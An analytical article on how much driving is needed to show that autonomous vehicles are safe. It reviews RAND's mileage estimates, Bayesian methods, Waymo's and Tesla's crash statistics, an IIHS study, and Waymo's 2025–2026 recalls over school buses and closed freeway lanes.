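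A record with no deaths puts an upper limit on the death rate, but testers may want to know the rate itself. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a car must drive to estimate it to within 20%. If testers count x deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √x deaths, or 1.96 ÷ √x as a share of x. To bring that share down to 20%, they need about 96 deaths, which is (1.96 ÷ 0.2)². At the human death rate, that would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

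RAND's researchers also calculated how far a car must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers if its true death rate is 20% lower. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the safer car about 43, a difference just large enough to show with 95% confidence that the car is safer. But about half the time, the car will by chance have more than 43 deaths, and the test will fail to show that it is safer. To have an 80% chance of showing it, the car must drive more than 11 billion miles. If its death rate were only 5% lower, it would have to drive 215 billion miles.

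### Why injuries and crashes need fewer miles

The required distance shrinks as the event becomes more common. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 71 times the number of deaths, so each answer for injuries is about 71 times smaller. Kalra and Paddock give these figures:

| What testers want to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
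|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no events during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Driving 10 million miles would allow no statistical conclusions about deaths, but by RAND's own figures it could show a good deal about injuries. Paddock was therefore too sweeping when she said in RAND's announcement, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), that even 10 million miles would allow no statistical conclusions about safety.

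By 2023, Waymo's researchers thought comparisons of crash rates could "start to yield statistically credible conclusions" (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, 2023). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes two comparisons of injury crashes, one after 7.1 million driverless miles and one after 56.7 million.

These distances are well short of the 161 million in the table because the improvement was much larger than 20%. Suppose a car causes 80% fewer injuries than human drivers. Over 8.2 million miles, human drivers would cause an average of 6.3 injuries, and the car has an 87% chance of causing two or fewer, which is enough for 95% confidence. To prove the same improvement in deaths with the same chance of success, the car would need 578 million miles.

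The human benchmark can also change. In 1994, the US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles, so a car could have shown that it matched human drivers with 173 million miles without a fatality, instead of 275 million. The rate has since stopped falling steadily. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, almost the same as in 2013.

### A bigger fleet

RAND's fleet of 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this figure "just silly". He points out that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years.

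Jones is right that the number of years depends on an arbitrary choice of fleet. American drivers cover 8.8 billion miles in little more than a day. But a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already released them, and RAND asked whether test driving could prove safety before release. Kalra and Paddock recommended other kinds of testing, pilot schemes and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. They didn't conclude that the cars had to stay off the roads until someone had driven all those miles.

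The basic argument is also older than self-driving cars. Ladkin (2025) complains in the same discussion that the RAND paper omits two similar results from aerospace, published more than 20 years earlier. Strigini (2025), who co-wrote one of them in 1993, explains that airliner designers wanted to claim less than one accident in a billion hours, but the flying they could do before certification added almost nothing to their confidence in that claim.

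Strigini agrees with critics that the calculation's assumptions are usually wrong. It assumes that every mile is equally risky and independent of the others, that the software doesn't change, and that future driving will be similar to the test. Yet he thinks the calculation is useful as a best case. If a company has driven too few miles to support its claim under these assumptions, it has also driven too few under less favorable ones.

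The assumption that crashes are independent is doubtful because cars running the same software have the same faults, so one unusual condition could cause several crashes at once. The number of crashes would then vary more than the formula allows for, and testers would need more miles for the same confidence.

### When the software changes

Companies update their software many times while a fleet accumulates its miles. Koopman (2025) warns that each update could invalidate the experience gathered before it, and that updates may come as often as weekly.

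The strict response to a software change is to start counting miles again from zero. *Certified Control* (2021) and *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, both take this view. Mobileye aims for a death rate 1,000 times lower than that of human drivers. It says proving this would take about 30 billion miles, and another 30 billion after any change to the planning or control software. Mobileye was promoting its own mathematical model of safe driving as the alternative, so it had a reason to make road testing look hopeless. But the strict rule is unworkable even for RAND's easier target, which takes 275 million miles to prove. To drive that far between weekly updates, a company would need about 65,000 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

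Researchers often pool the miles driven by different software versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts three software versions in Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 and estimates that the cars drove about 116 million miles in four cities during that period. If each version drove a third of that distance, each would have driven about 39 million miles.

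Pooling miles from different software versions can hide a version that is worse than the others, but restarting the count for each version wastes information. Millions of miles of evidence about braking should remain valid after a change to the passengers' screen, as long as someone has checked that the change affects nothing else. A retrained perception network is harder to judge, because retraining can have side effects.

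### How much earlier evidence counts

Bayesian statistics offers a compromise. It starts with a prior, the probability that a claim is true before the test, and updates it as evidence comes in. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a cautious version that needs only part of the prior and assumes the worst about the rest.

In their example, engineers are 90% sure before road testing that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because they have thoroughly checked its simple backup system. In the worst case, the car either only just meets this goal or is very slightly more dangerous than a human driver. The odds that it meets the goal start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1.

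After n miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of e^((p − ε) × n), where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the engineers' goal, a hundredth of p. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's distance.

The result depends heavily on the prior. Engineers who are 10% sure that the car meets the goal need 476 million miles, while those who are 50% sure need 273 million, almost exactly RAND's answer. Being 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than a human is a very strong belief to hold before any road testing, especially about a system with learned parts.

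The method can also require more miles than RAND's. If one person dies, the engineers with the 90% prior need about 1.6 billion miles by this method, compared with 435 million by RAND's. The worst case after a death is that a car meeting the goal would be almost perfect, which makes the death very strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

After an update, engineers can use the old miles if they have some reason to think the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death:

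| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The engineers were 90% sure that the old version met a very demanding goal, but they believe only that the new one is probably no worse. To use the old mileage, they therefore need strong evidence about what the update changed, from a source other than the mileage.

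A change of conditions raises the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in winter and is about to drive in summer with the same software. In its invented example, engineers are 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Further winter scenarios add less and less evidence. The researchers have not yet extended this version of the method to software updates.

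Careful statistics can't make up for missing detail in the records. A safety monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should, but a log may record that it failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that such records can make software look safer than it is, even when engineers try to interpret them cautiously.

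### Equal miles on different roads

A mile count also leaves out where the car drove. Zhao and colleagues describe road testing as a random sample of the situations a car will meet in normal use. That description holds only if the test routes resemble the roads the car will later drive on.

Suppose a company's driving software causes 0.05 injuries per million miles on quiet suburban roads in daylight and 5 per million at busy junctions at night. If the company's planned service drives 80% of its miles in the easy conditions and 20% in the hard ones, its injury rate would be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.04 per million miles, which is worse than the human rate of 0.77.

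Each fleet drives 3.9 million miles, the distance RAND calculates is needed to show that a fleet matches the human injury rate. The first fleet repeats the same easy roads and has an 82% chance of finishing without an injury, while the second drives the mixture planned for the service and has less than a 2% chance. If the first fleet finishes without an injury, the formula gives 95% confidence that the software is at least as safe as a human driver, even though the software would be more dangerous than a human driver in the planned service.

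The calculation is correct for the roads the first fleet drove, but the human benchmark is wrong for them because human drivers also crash less on easy roads. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) notes that human crash risk is higher at night, especially at weekends. Waymo's researchers adjust the human rate to the places and times in which the fleet drives in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024). This makes the comparison fair for the easy roads, but it gives no evidence about the busy junctions.

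More driving on the same roads doesn't help with this. If the first fleet drove four times as far, the margin of error in its injury rate for quiet suburban roads would halve, but testers would still learn nothing about busy junctions at night. Mileage determines how precisely testers can measure a crash rate, but doesn't show how varied or difficult the driving was.

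## What Waymo's and Tesla's mileage figures show

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel by the end of June 2026. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* reports, citing Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, that the company's customers had driven about 12 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) by July. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 11.3 Billion Miles* puts the fleet's pace in early summer at about 27 million miles a day, which would match Waymo's total in about ten days.

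Waymo's miles are still much better evidence about driverless cars than Tesla's. Nobody was in the driver's seat of Waymo's cars to correct the software, and Waymo publishes its mileage and crashes by city, so outsiders can recalculate its crash rates.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

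| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals are approximate and are calculated as if the human rates were exact, so they reflect chance variation in Waymo's count but not errors in the benchmark.

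Waymo counts crashes that were somebody else's fault and injuries to anyone inside or outside its car. The biggest improvement is at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of the expected 404. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians instead of the expected 93. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries instead of the expected 169, and they make up almost half of its total.

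The results also differ between cities:

| City | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Serious crashes: Waymo's and expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1 and 10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 2 and 33 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0 and 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 0 and 4 |
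| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 0 and 2 |

Waymo's own injury rate varies fairly little between cities, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The 90% reduction in San Francisco is therefore due more to the high injury rate of human drivers there than to better driving by Waymo's cars.

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for three cities, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of driving as far as Waymo did there without a serious crash. In Los Angeles, the chance would be roughly 1 in 20,000.

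### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for a comparison.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but dividing crashes by miles would make it look twice as dangerous. The average crash in American police data involves 1.8 vehicles, so this mistake would nearly double a driverless fleet's apparent crash rate relative to that of human drivers.

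NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so for every 68 in the records there are about 100 in total. Waymo corrects the human injury crash rate for this because it has to report every known injury crash of its own. Without the correction, its 82% reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

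Finally, Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This can change the benchmark far more than the correction for unreported crashes does. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) calculated 1.27 for a wider area that includes Oakland. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of streets.

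The adjustment is reasonable, since Waymo drives on crowded city streets, where people crash more often. But it makes the size of the improvement in San Francisco depend heavily on a model of where crashes happen. Against the lower benchmark, Waymo's injury rate would be 47% below the human rate instead of 90%. That comparison would also be unfair to Waymo because the company's count includes minor injuries that human drivers often don't report.

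The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. It also doesn't adjust for the age of human drivers' cars, but insurance data suggest that the cars' age explains little of the difference. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of 25 million driverless miles, injury claims were 92% lower than for human-driven vehicles in general and 90% lower than for recent human-driven models.

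Robotaxis often travel with nobody inside to hurt, which must lower their injury rate somewhat. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%.

The count of three serious crashes is less certain than it looks, because Waymo takes the severity of injuries from police reports. If a report hasn't arrived when Waymo publishes its figures, Waymo marks the severity as unknown.

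### An outside count of Waymo's crashes

The best check on these figures came in July 2026 from IIHS, a research organisation funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used a different method to decide which crashes to compare.

Companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, while human drivers generally have to report only crashes with injuries or significant damage. The researchers removed robotaxi crashes that a human driver probably wouldn't have reported, instead of estimating how many human crashes were missing from police records.

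The study began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering several companies, and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. It excluded 239 that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or occurred while a human was driving, and two more that had no usable description, which left 736.

The researchers then read each description and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They ignored damage to expensive sensors, because it can make a minor collision expensive. If an airbag deployed, they always counted the crash as reportable. They considered a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577.

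Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the yes and maybe cases in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same four urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement, as a few alternative counts show:

| Crashes counted for Waymo | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
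|---|---|---|---|
| Every driverless crash left after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Yes and maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Yes only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first count is unfair to Waymo because it compares every small bump with crashes that people reported to the police. The federal records offer a better test of the researchers' judgement. They mention police involvement in 68% of the yes cases, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. Applying those shares to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 with police involvement. Waymo's rate would still be about 59% below that of human drivers, so the main conclusion holds.

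Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle twice in two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91% below the human one. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times. Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had, but the confidence interval runs from 62% fewer to almost four times as many.

### Why the Austin result says so little

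Waymo's crash rate in the study was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have averaged 1.9 crashes over that distance, and two is the closest whole number.

One crash fewer would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. The 95% confidence interval runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo's later figures for Austin cover 21.1 million miles and are far more informative.

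The San Francisco result is based on 25 crashes, so it is firmer, but it probably understates the improvement. The human rate covers the whole urban area, including quieter streets than those Waymo used. Waymo (2025) also notes that California's police data systematically miss crashes that only damage property, which lowers the human rate. The official estimate of human mileage around San Francisco rose by more than a quarter in 2024, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in reporting.

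The IIHS study is independent of Waymo in method and funding, but it relies on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Its results run only to the end of 2024 and cover only Waymo's cars, because no other company publishes the driverless mileage the researchers needed. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

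Repeating the study for later years won't be simple, because the reporting rules changed in June 2025. Since then, companies have had to report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage, involved a single vehicle or began with their car striking something. They may therefore not have to report a minor crash in which another driver hits their car, though they must still report one in which their car hits another vehicle. Waymo has stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers, because no data on human drivers follow this rule. The change shouldn't affect counts of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which companies must still report.

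### What the record shows about deaths

RAND calculated that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to match human drivers, and Waymo's total is close to that. But Waymo doesn't give a separate figure for fatal crashes, and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

On the streets covered by the IIHS study, one human-driven vehicle was in a fatal crash for every 45 million miles. At that rate, the expected number for Waymo's 50 million miles in the study was roughly 1.1. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of the same result.

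Over 271.3 million miles, about six fatal crashes would be expected. Waymo had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so even if all three were fatal, that would be half as many as expected. But chance alone would produce three or fewer about 15% of the time. Showing an improvement with 95% confidence would require at most one fatal crash over that distance.

The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because the two share many causes, such as speeding and distraction. Waymo has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but they can't reveal a rare fault in the software itself that might kill someone.

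A crash rate also leaves out traffic violations that don't hurt anyone. As Teoh and colleagues point out, human drivers include people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a car can crash less often than the average driver and still drive worse than a careful person.

### Tesla's 12 billion miles had a human in the car

Tesla's total consists of miles driven under human supervision. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence supporting European approval, lists the driver's ability to take over as one reason for the low collision rate.

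Suppose the software alone would have a major collision every 50,000 miles, and drivers prevent 99% of them. The record would then show one major collision every 5 million miles. Another billion supervised miles would make that figure more precise, but Tesla still couldn't tell how often the software would crash without a driver unless it could work out how many collisions drivers had prevented.

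Tesla has nevertheless treated total mileage as a milestone on the way to unsupervised driving. According to Electrek, Elon Musk first indicated that 6 billion miles would be enough and later raised the figure to 10 billion. Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion in early May 2026. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October the company was promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year. More miles give Tesla more training examples, especially of rare situations. But neither figure comes with a crash rate that the software must achieve on its own, so reaching either one doesn't prove that the software is safe.

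### Eight times safer, or two

In its safety report, Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or a similar single-use safety device deploys. It attributes the collision to Full Self-Driving if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so the crash still counts if the driver takes over at the last moment. In November 2025, Tesla reported 715 such collisions in 3.6 billion miles in North America, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). By 2026, Tesla's figure was one collision every 5.3 million miles.

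How good that looks depends on the comparison. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives Tesla's figures for other driving:

| Comparison group | Miles per major collision | Advantage of supervised Full Self-Driving |
|---|---|---|
| All US drivers, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 | 8 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
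| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

The last row is the most relevant because it compares similar cars that have the same emergency braking. Koopman made this point about the November 2025 report in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks many newer safety features. When he compared Tesla's figure for Full Self-Driving on highways with the figure for manually driven Teslas that had active safety features, the advantage fell from 5.9 times to 1.8 times.

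The definitions of a crash don't match either. For the US average, Tesla uses a government sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. A car can need towing without its airbags deploying, so that average includes some crashes that Tesla's own count leaves out.

Tesla replies that this sample is the closest available match, because the other national databases cover either mostly minor crashes or only fatal ones. It accepts that its estimate may be too high or too low, and says its conclusion depends mainly on comparing Teslas with other Teslas. This reply is a fair defence of the overall claim, but it doesn't justify showing customers the eight-fold figure.

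The mix of roads is the other large problem. In Tesla's figures, ordinary drivers have a major collision about three times as often per mile off the highway as on it. The share of supervised miles driven off the highway rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). With a threefold difference in risk, that change would raise the overall collision rate by about 7% even if the software and its drivers performed as well as before.

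Tesla partly addresses this by separating types of road. In the evidence for Europe, cars using the system had 69% fewer major collisions on main roads than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, 50% fewer on smaller city roads and 40% fewer on local streets. The national figures for human drivers are less reliable because the government data have no matching split between highways and other roads, so Tesla estimated one from its own manually driven cars.

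Even on the same type of road, drivers may switch the system on when conditions are easy. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet figures don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and says readers should treat them "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". To partly address this, it tested the system on fixed routes in six European cities and recorded the weather and time of day. It reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 tests of interactions with features such as crosswalks. The system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77, none of which Tesla classes as safety-critical.

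Koopman also argues that a five-second window is too short, since NHTSA uses 30 seconds, and that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. Tesla withholds details of its federal crash reports, so outsiders can't check how much this matters. He concludes that "we can conclude nothing useful" about the system's safety. That was fair for the claim about highways in 2025, but it's a little too strong for the later figures by type of road. Those figures make it plausible that an attentive driver using the system crashes less often than one driving without it, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the system.

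### Two million miles without a driver

Tesla's driverless mileage comes from its robotaxis. On 22 January 2026, the company began removing safety monitors from the cars, and the driverless ones had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, according to Motorhead. That is about one driverless mile for every 6,000 supervised miles.

In July, Tesla's AI chief claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead's count of NHTSA reports includes six driverless crashes in May and June, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable. By the end of September, the count had reached 24 driverless crashes, at least one of which put someone in hospital. Another 19 crashes had happened with a safety monitor on board.

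The crash reports don't establish the claim in Motorhead's headline that Tesla's robotaxis have become less safe than humans. Twenty-four crashes in 2 million miles is 12 per million, about three times the human rate in the IIHS study. But the human rate covers only crashes that people reported to the police, and most of the companies' federal reports in that study described smaller ones. If 17% of Tesla's reported crashes are police-reportable, as for Waymo's driverless cars, its comparable rate is about 2 per million miles, half the human rate. If half of them are, the rate is about 6, which is above the human rate. The reporting rules now exclude more of the minor crashes, so Tesla's police-reportable share could well be higher than Waymo's was.

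Electrek's calculation has the same weakness. It compares 14 reported crashes in about 800,000 robotaxi miles with the human crash rate in similar cities, and puts the robotaxi rate at roughly four times the human one. Most of those miles were also driven with a safety monitor in the car.

The reports also don't show that the robotaxis are getting worse. Crashes rose in August and September, as Motorhead says, but mileage rose faster. The robotaxis had at least 16 crashes per million miles up to Tesla's announcement in July and at most about 11 afterwards, though the counts are too small to prove an improvement.

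Tesla's crash record is also harder to interpret because remote operators sometimes steer its cars. In five of the 43 crashes, an operator was steering, usually after the car had stopped or couldn't go on by itself. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and another robotaxi company, Zoox. Waymo's remote staff give its cars information and advice but don't normally steer them. A crash caused by a remote driver shows that the software needed help, even though it wasn't driving at the time. Passengers are exposed to mistakes by both the software and the remote drivers.

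Tesla's driverless mileage is still too small to settle the question. Even the 3.9 million miles RAND calculated for injuries would be enough only if the fleet caused none.

### Simulated miles and human takeovers

Companies also publish counts of simulated miles, which are even harder to compare. A simulated mile on an empty road counts the same as one in which a child runs out from behind a van. A company can also raise its count by running the same mile a thousand times with tiny changes, or by choosing a simpler simulator that runs faster. Waymo says its software has the experience of hundreds of human lifetimes, counting road and simulated miles, but that figure reflects how much practice the software has had rather than how well it drives.

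Takeovers by safety drivers happen on real roads, but how often they happen depends on the driver as much as the car. Suppose two companies test identical software. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so every 1,000 miles. The other tells its drivers to wait until a crash seems likely, and they do so every 20,000 miles. The second company's software would look 20 times better, although its tests would be more dangerous.

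Companies can also improve their figures by testing on easier roads or by counting only the takeovers they judge necessary. They would also have to decide whether to count advice from a remote assistant, or only cases where a remote operator steers the car. If a company keeps its routes and its instructions to drivers the same, a fall in takeovers may show that its software is improving. Engineers can learn more than they would from the count by simulating what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

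## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would, yet in September 2025 some of them began driving past school buses that had stopped for children. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its left side, is out, because children may be about to cross the road and the bus can hide them.

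The incident that first drew NHTSA's attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September. A driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that there had probably been other similar incidents.

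There had been school bus incidents, mostly in Austin. By late November, the city's school district had documented 19 violations and had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during student pickup and drop-off. Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall.

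### A courtesy to buses

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, and this feature had not caused the problem before. Then a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path.

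A test of the prediction software alone might well have shown an improvement. The failure happened only when an older feature used the new predictions, and Waymo's tests of the August release evidently missed that combination.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. It believed the new software handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

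On 10 December Waymo filed a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, covering 3,067 vehicles. Every car already had the new software, so none had to go to a garage. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

By then, the Austin district had complained that the fix wasn't working. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that five of the district's 19 incidents came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. But the rollout only began that day, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. Incidents after 17 November are better evidence of whether the fix worked.

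### The query of November 2026

One of these happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026 and seems to have had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus coming the other way. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without a crash.

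The November fix stopped the software from giving priority to clearing the bus's path, but it couldn't correct a wrong answer from a remote assistant 1,000 miles away. Engineers who tested only the driving software would have missed this failure, because it also depended on what the assistant could see and how long they had to look.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

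A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA withholds the total number of incidents from its public summary. Bot Mutiny also could not check Waymo's statement about citations. Even if the statement is right, a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, especially if the bus has no camera.

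The fix may have reduced the failure rate substantially even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 35 more passed between then and the query. If the cars met the same number of buses each week, the failure rate could have fallen by 70% and most of the incidents would still have come after the fix. If the fleet grew, the rate could have fallen by even more with the same result. But a fix that removed the problem would have left almost no later incidents, however many weeks passed.

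### Closed lanes and a hidden police officer

Waymo's cars also had problems on freeways again after a fix. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The new software was meant to recognise the zones better, give them more weight and slow the car if it might already be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

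Those 13 incidents happened on three dates, so they may not be independent evidence of how common the fault is.

Eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another Waymo car tried to get past police who were deliberately slowing the traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In mid-November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". On 18 November, Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city (Weaver, 2026, in *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*) but kept its cars running on other roads.

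The next day, Waymo filed two recalls. The first covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. At the end of November, the company was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

The second recall concerns cars that might stop correctly for a police officer directing traffic by hand but then fail to stay stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer before something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

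A test with an officer in plain sight would not have revealed this problem. Testers would have had to hide the officer after the signal, perhaps behind a passing lorry, and check that the car still waited. Uber's software had a loosely similar weakness in 2018, when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

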